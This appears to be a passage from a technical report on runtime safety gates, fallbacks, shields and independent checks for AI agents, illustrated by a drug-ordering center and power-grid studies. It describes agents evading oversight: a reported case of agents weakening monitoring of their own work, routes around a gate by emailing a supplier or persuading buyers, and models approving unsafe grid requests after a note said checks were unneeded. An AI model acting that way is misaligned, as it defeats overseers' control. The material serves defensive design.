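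Analyzing a model's internals has helped only a little so far. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for individual attention layers, which combine information from different words, in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) also analyzes one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the whole model. The desired property may also be false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Newer models are probably less sensitive to such changes, but they are much larger.

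A proof about even a small network covers only the property specified. Giraud and colleagues' worst-case training improved the voltage bounds on the largest grid but made the network worse at matching supply to demand. The real power its voltages implied for each customer load was off by about 15% on average, compared with 10% after ordinary training, and the voltage bounds alone would not show an operator this error.

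The input region can be wrong too. The proof for the center's fallback assumes that hospitals take at most 180 units a day, so it does not cover the earlier example in which they took 250. Similarly, the power-flow proofs do not apply once a new data center pushes a district's load above 100% of nominal.

The proofs also assume that the model of the operation is accurate. In the drone benchmark, a small neural network models the physics of flight, so the proofs apply to that network and not to a real drone. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the environment among the open problems for learned controllers. If deliveries at the center started to take six days instead of five, the proof that the stock position stays between 900 and 1,200 would remain valid, because the delay does not affect the stock position. But the shelf would close below its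 reserve much more often.

Finally, most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network that narrowly meets a limit in the proof may slightly miss it in operation. Some researchers instead verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code with known answers for testing tools that do this. A simpler precaution is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the operation needs.

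### Proving the gate and the fallback instead

Since nobody can verify the language model, Zheng and colleagues recommend verifying the parts around it, whose correct behavior engineers can state exactly. At the center, these are the gate, the fallback and the interface code that connects them to the records and the supplier. The property for the gate is:

for all I, O and q, if the gate approves q, then 900 ≤ I + O + q ≤ 1,200 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 180.

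The statement does not depend on where q came from, so the proof remains valid when the supplier of the language model releases a new version. The center would still have to repeat its tests of the agent.

Interface code also needs a proof, because it can change an order after the gate has approved it. For example, if the supplier sells the drug in boxes of ten and the code sends an approved order for 100 units as 100 boxes, 1,000 units will arrive. The proof must show that the quantity sent always equals the quantity approved.

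Other faults appear only over several actions. Suppose the stock position is 1,000 and the agent submits two orders for 150 in quick succession. If the record of open orders has not yet updated, the gate calculates 1,150 both times and approves both orders, which brings the position to 1,300. *Tether* (2026) addresses such faults with proofs that cover action sequences of any length. Engineers state a property that must always hold, such as that secret data never reaches the agent. A language model then tries to write a proof by induction, showing that if the property holds after some number of actions, it also holds after one more. If the rules are faulty, the engineers instead look for a sequence of actions that exposes the fault.

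*Tether* uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate for agents that use software tools, is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it admits only actions the policy allows. Using AI to write such proofs is fairly safe because Lean rejects wrong proofs.

AI also greatly reduces the work needed to produce these proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write code and prove that it met each specification. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures do not show which language is easiest. Current models are stronger than the ones tested.

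Programs with loops and many interacting functions are harder to verify. In *ConVer* (2026), a language model writes down what each function assumes and guarantees, and a conventional tool checks the code against these statements. *ConVer* reports that this raised the success rate on 24 complex programs from 42% to 62%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it verified 7 of 11 programs in another set, and the four it failed on needed complicated statements linking several functions. The center's gate only adds and compares a few numbers, so it should be much easier to verify.

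A correct proof can still be about the wrong rule. If a language model left the units on order out of the storage limit, as in the earlier example, Lean would accept a proof that the gate enforces the faulty limit. People therefore need to read the stated property carefully, even if they never read the proof.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) similarly separates what Lean has checked from what engineers assume when they apply the result to a real system. One such assumption is that every action passes through the gate. If the center's agent can also email the supplier, it can place an order without going through the gate.

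## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

The center can prove that its gate and its fallback are correct, but it still has to combine them with an agent that nobody can verify. Control engineers have handled this problem since the 1990s with the *Simplex architecture*, which they first developed to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

- a capable controller that nobody has verified (here, the agent);
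- a simple controller that engineers have verified (the fallback);
- a monitor that decides at each step which of the two is in control (the gate).

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how the parts work together. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system used the aircraft's path and no information about the pilot, just as the center's gate checks an order regardless of which model proposed it.

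### The recoverability test

A gate that waits until a limit is about to break will often act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it breaks no limit yet, but nobody could stop it in time. It is recoverable only if

v² ≤ 2ad,

where v is its speed, d is the distance to the wall, and a is the strongest deceleration that the brakes can produce. If the brakes can take 8 meters per second off the speed every second, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 meters.

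The gate should therefore allow an action only if the fallback could still keep the system within every limit afterwards. Engineers can calculate in advance which states the fallback can recover from, as with the formula for the car, so the gate only has to check whether the next state is one of them. For complicated systems, nobody can calculate these states exactly, and a cautious estimate may leave out many of them.

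The gate can instead simulate what the fallback would do from the next state. Because the simulation can't run forever, it has to end in a state that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling in clear airspace. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

Suppose the medical center's stock position on Monday morning is 820, with 420 units on the shelf and 400 on order. The agent proposes to order 40. The stock on the shelf would be enough for that day, because hospitals take at most 180 units. But the order would raise the stock position to only 860, and the center's limits allow for hospitals taking 750 units over the six days to Saturday. If they did, the center would end Saturday with 110 units, 40 below the reserve. No later order could prevent this, because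 Tuesday's order does not arrive until Sunday.

The gate therefore rejects the order of 40, and the fallback orders 80, which brings the position to 900. Any order from 80 to 180 would have passed. The upper limit comes from the dock, since the storage limit would allow 380.

The limit of 900 also ensures that the fallback can act the next day. After any admitted order, Tuesday starts with between 720 and 1,200 units, a range the fallback's proof already covers. If the gate had admitted the order for 40 and hospitals had taken 180 units, Tuesday would have started with 680. The fallback would have needed 220 units, more than the dock can receive.

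### When the prediction is wrong

The center's arithmetic is exact as long as its assumptions hold, but predictions about a moving machine are only approximate. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design on a small wheeled robot that had to stay within one meter of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering and let the gate switch to a verified fallback. The gate made a decision every 0.05 seconds.

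In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters. The same check failed badly on the real robot. The table adds up the results for three path curvatures and three fallback setups.

| How far ahead the gate predicted | Fallback takeovers | Breaches of the one-meter limit | Furthest distance from the path |
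|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, which probably explains much of the difference. Predicting further ahead makes the fallback take over earlier, which leaves room for these errors. But Jäger and colleagues found the safe setting by trial, so the margin is not part of the proof. By the 3/n rule, 70 takeovers without a breach show only that fewer than about 4% of takeovers would fail.

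A neural network also drove the robot on an outdoor track, with a prediction 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 meters of its path.

### Shields for discrete decisions

A *shield* applies the recoverability test to an agent that chooses from a limited number of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calculates the shield before the agent starts learning. It treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the designers' model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can go on avoiding unsafe states whatever the environment does, so a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

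To find the safe states, a program starts with every state that breaks no limit. It removes any state from which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. At the center, the program would start with morning stock positions from 720 to 1,200. If hospitals take at most 180 units a day, it would remove none of them, because the fallback can always return stock to 900.

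If daily demand could reach 200, the program would remove every position, because deliveries of 180 a day cannot keep up with that demand forever. It would first remove positions from 720 to 739, since even the largest order at 720 leaves 700 the next morning. It would then remove positions from 740 to 759, because they could now lead to a removed position, and so on until none remained.

This result is too pessimistic, since the center also assumes that hospitals take at most 750 units in any six days. A model that tracked recent demand would leave some positions in the set, but it would have many more states to check. Shield designers often must choose between a coarse model that blocks too much and a detailed one that takes too long to analyze.

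The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. It can also enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it opens. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that builds shields automatically for small simulated worlds. It builds the model from the simulator and calculates the shield once, before training begins. Designers can also set how much risk the shield allows.

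### Control barrier functions

For quantities that change smoothly, such as speed or voltage, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The gate admits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state),

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the system starts in a safe state, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value after k steps, so it never becomes negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives this short proof.

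The value of γ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe region. At the center, let h be the morning stock position P minus 720. In the worst case, hospitals take 180 units, so the next morning's position is P + q − 180, where q is the order. The condition then becomes

q ≥ 180 − γ × (P − 720).

With a position of 820 and γ = 1, the smallest permitted order is 80, as before. With γ = 0.5 it rises to 130, and with γ = 0.2 to 160. Smaller values of γ keep the system further from the edge, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains for moving vehicles.

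A small γ can also leave the gate with no order to permit. With γ = 0.2 and a position of 1,150, the condition requires an order of at least 94, but the store has room for only 50. The guarantee holds only if every safe state has at least one permitted action, which at the center requires a γ of at least 0.375.

When a proposed action fails the condition, the gate usually replaces it with the nearest action that passes. According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies such filters to assisted race driving, this corrects the system more smoothly than switching suddenly to the fallback. But it generally protects a smaller set of states than the fallback could recover from.

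Choosing the nearest safe action may also make a larger correction necessary later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) notes that the usual filter minimizes the current correction without considering future ones. For example, if the center's position is 900 and the agent orders nothing, the gate makes no change, but after a day of heavy demand it would have to force an order of 180.

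### Retries and certified sets

The center's gate only adds and compares numbers, but some gates use a check that can be wrong, such as random simulations or a learned model that scores each proposal. Designers may measure such a gate's unsafe-approval rate on one proposal at a time. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate can be misleading when the agent is allowed to try again after a rejection.

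As in the earlier example of retries, the chance of an error grows with repeated attempts. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate wrongly approves 5% of them, with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. Varied proposals can get an unsafe action approved even if the agent isn't looking for a weakness. If the errors are not independent, the chance after 10 proposals can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

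Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate calculate the set of allowed actions before the agent chooses. They then limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If it contains none, the agent cannot get an unsafe action approved, no matter how many times it tries or whether it sees the set in advance. They prove that no weaker condition gives a guarantee that holds for every agent.

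Suppose the center's stock count is uncertain and the true position is between 800 and 840. An order is in the certified set only if it is safe at every position in that range. At 800, the smallest safe order is 100, so the set shrinks from 80–180 to 100–180. The fallback would also have to use 800 as the position and order 100.

Ranges for several quantities need care because they all have to be right at once. If a grid operator has 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% chance of falling within its stated range, the chance that all 13 do is only about 51%.

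### The bound and its assumptions

Wan and colleagues prove that, over T decisions,

probability of breaking a limit ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Each α is the largest chance that the certified set contains an unsafe action at that step. The last term, η, is the risk that remains from the design, for example if demand exceeds what the designers planned for. The bound stays the same if the operator replaces the agent, even with a hostile one. A worse agent only makes the fallback take over more often.

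If the center's gate has a daily α of one in 100,000, this adds up to about 0.4% over a year. Six-day demand exceeds 750 on about 0.1% of days, so the chance of closing below the reserve at least once a year could be almost 40% by the same kind of sum. Nearly all of this risk is in η, so a better gate would barely reduce it. For a complete stock-out, six-day demand would have to exceed 900, which is six standard deviations above the mean. If demand is normally distributed, the gate's 0.4% is the larger part of the stock-out risk.

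The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Every action goes through the gate.
- The agent cannot weaken the check through what it submits. A rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence would break this assumption.
- The design-time argument is correct, including the claim that the fallback can take over after any approved action.
- Each α holds for every agent and every history, not just for the agent in the tests.

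Wan and colleagues recommend an exact calculation for the check itself, like the one used at the center. The only statistical risk at run time is then that the gate estimates the current state wrongly. The paper is purely theoretical and its proof covers a single gate, so an operation with separate gates for ordering and transport would need a new analysis.

### What the gate cannot observe

The center's data may not show which of two situations it is in. Suppose its position of 820 includes a delivery of 100 units that the supplier may have canceled, so the true position is either 820 or 720. An order of 100 is safe at 820 but not at 720. Wan and colleagues prove that any gate facing such a choice must satisfy

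α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the chance that the gate allows an unsafe action when the delivery has been canceled, β is the chance that it rejects the order of 100 when the delivery is on its way, and δ measures how well the data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If the records look the same whether or not the delivery is coming, δ is 0. A gate that accepts the order 95% of the time when the delivery is coming must then accept it at least 95% of the time when it isn't. If a tracking service raised δ to 0.9, the center could hold α at 1%, but the gate would still reject a safe order at least 9% of the time.

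The center can avoid the problem by choosing an order that is safe in both cases. An order of 180 brings the position to either 900 or 1,000, both of which are acceptable. If the doubtful delivery were 150 units, the lower position would be 670, and no permitted order would be safe in both cases. The fallback would then have to order 180 and alert a buyer. The center could also remove the doubt by requiring the supplier to confirm every cancellation. The formula covers missing information, but data that somebody has corrupted need separate protection.

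### Closing every other route

Even a rarely used route around the gate, such as email to the supplier, can let through more unsafe orders than the gate's own errors do. Suppose 5% of the agent's orders are unsafe and it sends 2% of its orders, safe and unsafe alike, by email. However good the gate is, about one order in 1,000 will then be unsafe and unchecked, or about one every three years if the agent places one order a day.

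The center should therefore give only the gate the password for the supplier's ordering system. The agent should be unable to email the supplier or edit the limits, the gate's code or its log. Tampering is a practical concern, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring of their work. The agent could also bypass the gate by sending a message that persuades a buyer to phone in an extra order, so buyers need to enter such orders through the gate too.

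In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this separation into a computer that controlled a small rover. The computer ran two isolated systems. One ran the neural network and was connected to the internet. The other ran the gate and the fallback, had no internet connection, and was the only one that could operate the motors. The neural network could only write its proposed speed and direction to shared memory, which the second system read.

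To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the neural network's commands, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 meters per second. The gate reduced the speed near walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision. This was a mild test, because the simulated attacker changed only the network's output and did not try to break the isolation.

### Unnecessary stops, switching and delay

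A cautious gate can prevent accidents but make the system nearly useless. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car whose neural network failed to detect a stationary obstacle. Their gate used a laser scanner and could brake the car to a stop. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone and in none with the gate.

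When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car could safely drive past. The car finished all ten runs with the network alone, but only one with the gate, because the gate braked for obstacles that were not in the car's way. When the researchers let the gate use the network's estimate of where the lanes were, the car finished seven of the ten runs, still without a collision.

This improvement makes the gate depend on part of the system it is supposed to check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection works and is independent of obstacle detection. If both fail together, the new gate can be less safe than the original, though never worse than having no gate. The tests also included no other traffic.

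Another remedy is to tell the planner which limit it broke and let it try again. In a separate simulator, this allowed the car to steer around the obstacle and finish 29 of 39 runs. Each new plan must pass the same exact check, so retries do not add risk as they do with a statistical test.

A gate can also switch back and forth between the agent and the fallback, which engineers call *chattering*. In a machine, chattering wears out motors and makes movement jerky. At the center, the gate might alternate every few days between an agent that aims for a stock position of 1,150 and a fallback that aims for 900. The supplier could then receive orders that jump between zero and 180, even though each order passes the gate.

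The usual way to prevent repeated switching between the agent and the fallback is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the agent than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. They used an index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback could recover it. The fallback took over at 1 and returned control only when the index fell below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues used two fallbacks and allowed a switch between them only if the new one would recover faster. This limits the number of switches in each recovery.

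Finally, the check takes time, both to solve the optimization problem and to send messages. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) lists these delays among the reasons that real filters fall short of their theory. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which was still acceptable because the robot had 50 milliseconds for each decision. On the pendulum, a full cycle, including the neural network, took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Designers therefore have to plan for the slowest case, and the fallback should take over if an answer arrives late.

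Speed hardly matters for an agent that places one order a day. The center holds each order for two hours before sending it, and the stock record may change meanwhile, so the gate should repeat its check just before the order goes out.

### Safe moves and failed missions

A gate can approve a series of actions that are each safe but together defeat the purpose of the operation. An agent that routes a delivery van, for example, could obey every speed and weight limit and still use up the driver's permitted hours before the van reaches the last hospital. To prevent this, the gate has to track the remaining hours and stops, and check that the van can still finish its round.

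Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested such a gate in a highway simulator. The car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The researchers inserted faults into its high-level commands, such as an instruction that made it skip a checkpoint. Each setup had 108 runs.

| Setup | Missions completed | Runs in which the gate detected the mission fault |
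|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex gate that checks only driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Gate that also checks the mission | 73% | 59% |

The ordinary Simplex gate did not help, because the faulty commands were often safe to carry out. In a smaller test with a learned driver, the mission-level gate raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

Predicting further ahead helped here too. When the gate predicted only one or two steps, the car completed just over half of its missions, and the fallback took over about three times as often as with four steps. With four steps, the gate also rejected 8% of good commands in runs without faults.

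Most of the remaining failures came from the fallback, which could only slow the car and keep it in its lane. The fallback had taken over in all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analyzed, and late or missing detection contributed to only nine.

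## Giving the safety check its own evidence

The medical center's agent and its gate read the same stock record. Suppose a clerk enters a delivery of 100 units twice. The record shows 500 units on the shelf and 400 on order, but the shelf holds only 400. The agent orders nothing, and the gate approves because a stock position of 900 satisfies the reserve limit. The true position is 800, so if hospitals take 750 units over the next six days, the center ends with 50, which is 100 below its reserve.

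The gate's agreement with the agent added no safety because both relied on the same wrong number, even though the gate's arithmetic was right and its proof still holds. If the agent and the gate each miss 1% of dangers for unrelated reasons, they both miss about one in 10,000. If every miss comes from the same wrong records, they both miss one in 100. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when two safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing.

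### Programs that fail together

One defense against software faults is to run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and take the majority answer. Calculations of the benefit usually assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and every version had to pass 200 test cases.

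In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 versions gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Given the versions' failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times if they had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight versions failed together. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so having different teachers did not prevent them.

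Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. The original paper limits its conclusion to one small program and does not call the method useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

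In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. They came from different models, coding tools and programming languages, yet two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was using the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

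Majority voting still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Different designs are therefore worth having, but multiplying their failure rates greatly exaggerates the benefit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts different designs as protection only if they are also independent. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides its reviews of digital safety systems in reactors, includes these criteria:

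- Each safeguard can perform the safety function without the other.
- The safeguards share no power supply, memory or communication link whose failure could stop that function.
- They share no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect both.
- Operators check regularly that each one still works.

The center's gate is very different from a language model, but it fails the second criterion because it uses the same stock record as the agent.

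### Correct checks on wrong records

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measured how much wrong records weaken a gate for power-grid agents. The gate simulates each proposed action on a test grid with 14 connection points before deciding whether to release it. In 500 trials that imitated an attack, a random generator standing in for the agent produced 421 unsafe proposals, and the gate released none of them. Rafy points out that this shows only that the gate follows its own rule, because the same grid model also decided which proposals counted as unsafe.

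Rafy then supplied the gate with data that differed from the true state of the grid. The table shows the share of unsafe actions the gate approved.

| Error in the gate's data | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loads too high or too low, by up to the stated error | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Every true line rating lower than the recorded one | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

If the record gives a line a rating of 100 MW but the line can carry only 80 MW, an action that puts 90 MW on it passes the check. Errors in the loads did less damage because some were too high and others too low, so they partly canceled, while the overstated ratings all pushed the check toward approval. The check rejected no safe actions in any of these tests, so operators would have had no wrongful rejections to alert them that the records were wrong.

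### Independent meters on a simulated grid

The errors in *TwinGridShield* were random or uniform. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) also tested gates against an attacker. One simulation of a local grid with 123 connection points represented the real grid. A second simulation, built from the operator's records and measurements, supplied the gate's information about that grid. The grid has 26 solar installations, whose output raises the voltage, so the operator caps how much they may export. Each of the 1,654 requests was to raise some of these caps.

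Voltage had to stay between 95% and 105% of its nominal value. Every request would have brought the highest voltage on the grid to between 104% and 106.5%, close to the upper limit. The ordinary gate estimated the state of the grid, ran a power-flow calculation and applied standard tests for bad data. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When an attacker controlled the measurements that the solar installations reported, it approved 95% of unsafe requests.

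Xia's improved gate also reads customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel. It follows three design rules.

The first rule is to check the safety claim itself instead of checking whether the estimate looks right. At each chosen meter, the gate tests whether

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 105%.

Suppose a false estimate puts the voltage at 103.8%, a meter reads 104.4%, and the request would add 0.9 points. The predicted voltage is 104.7% based on the estimate but 105.3% based on the meter, so the gate rejects the request. At the points the gate meters, an approved request can push the voltage past the limit by no more than the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise.

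The meter readings must also be able to override the other data. Xia added the same four readings to the ordinary gate's estimate, which also used the false measurements. With both gates tuned to reject the same share of safe requests, this version approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check.

The second rule is to use information that an attacker cannot change to choose the meters and predict the effect of the request. The gate reads the meters where it predicts the largest voltage rise. When Xia instead chose the meters with the highest estimated voltage, an estimate that false data can lower, unsafe approvals by the direct check increased from 3.2% to 15%.

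The third rule is to try part of the action first if the records may be wrong. The gate releases a quarter or half of the requested increase and compares the change at the meters with its prediction. This catches some errors that meter readings alone don't reveal. For example, a local grid has three separate circuits, called phases, and the records may list a solar installation on the wrong one. The simulation then predicts the rise on the wrong phase.

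| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false measurements | Unsafe requests approved with a wrong phase in the records | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a safety margin of 0.5 points | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a safety margin of 1 point | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the same solar installations | 94% | 41% | 3% |
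| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Smart meters, used to recheck the limit | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| The same, with a partial trial | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

The wrong-phase column shows that the meters are not fully independent of the simulation. Their phase labels come from the same records the simulation uses, so one clerical error can affect both.

Rejecting 22% of safe requests is a substantial drawback, but these requests were unusually close to the limit. Without the partial trial, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests that would have ended within 0.25 points of the limit and only 1% of those more than 0.75 points away. More meters improve safety but cause more false alarms. With one meter, the full gate approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen meters, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and rejected 37% of safe ones.

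Xia then let the attacker tailor the false data to each gate. At first the improved gate approved 87% of unsafe requests, because its predicted rise still depended on what the solar installations reported. Xia changed it to predict from the operator's own commands, and the figure fell to 20%. The gate that mixed the meter readings into its estimate still approved 78% after the same change. The improved gate did better on serious cases, approving 1.7% of requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a point. The attacker chose from a fixed set of 18 attacks, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often.

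### When checking is optional

Xia also put the language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in charge of the requests. Reading the independent meters was optional, and with no gate, the models read them in 89% to 100% of cases. Across 174 unsafe requests with false measurements, none of the models' decisions broke the voltage limit, while a script that relied on the estimate broke it every time.

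But their caution sometimes failed. In some runs, the company behind the request wrote in a note that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Opus approved none. When the records listed the wrong phase, the three models caused five violations in 69 attempts. An enforced gate would have stopped seven of the eight violations across both cases.

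Putting the checking procedure in the prompt did not replace the gate. In the wrong-phase cases, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These differences are too small to show whether the instructions helped or harmed. The models were also cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the requested increase in safe cases. The trusting script released 96% when the gate supervised it, so a good gate can make a simple agent more useful than a careful one.

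In a second study, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call compulsory did not reduce their violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly approved. For a script that never called the gate, compulsory checking prevented all 72 violations but also stopped every release. Compulsory checking therefore adds little when an agent already calls the gate, but it protects the grid if a later model or a misleading note changes that behavior. The study covers only one family of models.

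### One AI model checking another

Some decisions have no meter to read. The center might want a second language model to judge whether the agent's reason for a large order makes sense. The chance that both models accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

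*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to 15 open models. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second method of reading the models' internal activity. In the example above, the lower correlation would reduce joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a reviewer that accepts only 5% of false claims would reduce them to 2.9%. Choosing a more accurate reviewer can therefore reduce joint errors more than choosing one from a different developer.

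Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel as a whole did no better than its best member. These questions are ambiguous even to people, which probably lowers the scores, but Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes when the models chose the better of two answers.

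More accurate models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to agree more often when they are wrong. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports much less overlap in the errors of three leading models that checked agents' work, only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The overlap seems to depend on the task, so an operator has to measure it on its own cases.

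A second model is most likely to help when it replaces a model's review of its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers about medical images. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the model had produced that answer itself, even though the answers were unlabeled.

The reviewer also has to be capable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than its different origin. A small model from another developer did no better than the original model. The study is small, and a partial check on other data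 was inconclusive.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) suggests running the checker twice on cases known to be wrong, as an inexpensive test of whether more reviews are worth paying for. If the checker accepts mostly the same wrong cases both times, further reviews by that model will add little, and the money is better spent on another kind of model, a software tool or a new source of evidence.

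Operators can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues separately ask both models whether a claim and its opposite are true. At the center, the two claims could be "this order brings the stock position to at least 900" and "this order leaves it below 900." If both models accept both claims, they share an error. If both consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the error. A gate can settle this question by addition, and models cannot find the missing 100 units by rereading the same stock record.

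### Finding and testing what the safeguards share

The center can begin by listing where each number in the safety check comes from.

| Input | Source for the agent and the gate | Separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Usable units on the shelf | Stock record | Daily count by staff |
| Units on order | Center's order log | Supplier's list of open orders |
| Storage and dock capacity | Operating manual | Inspection by the warehouse manager |
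| Delivery time | Fixed at five days | Arrival times logged at the dock |

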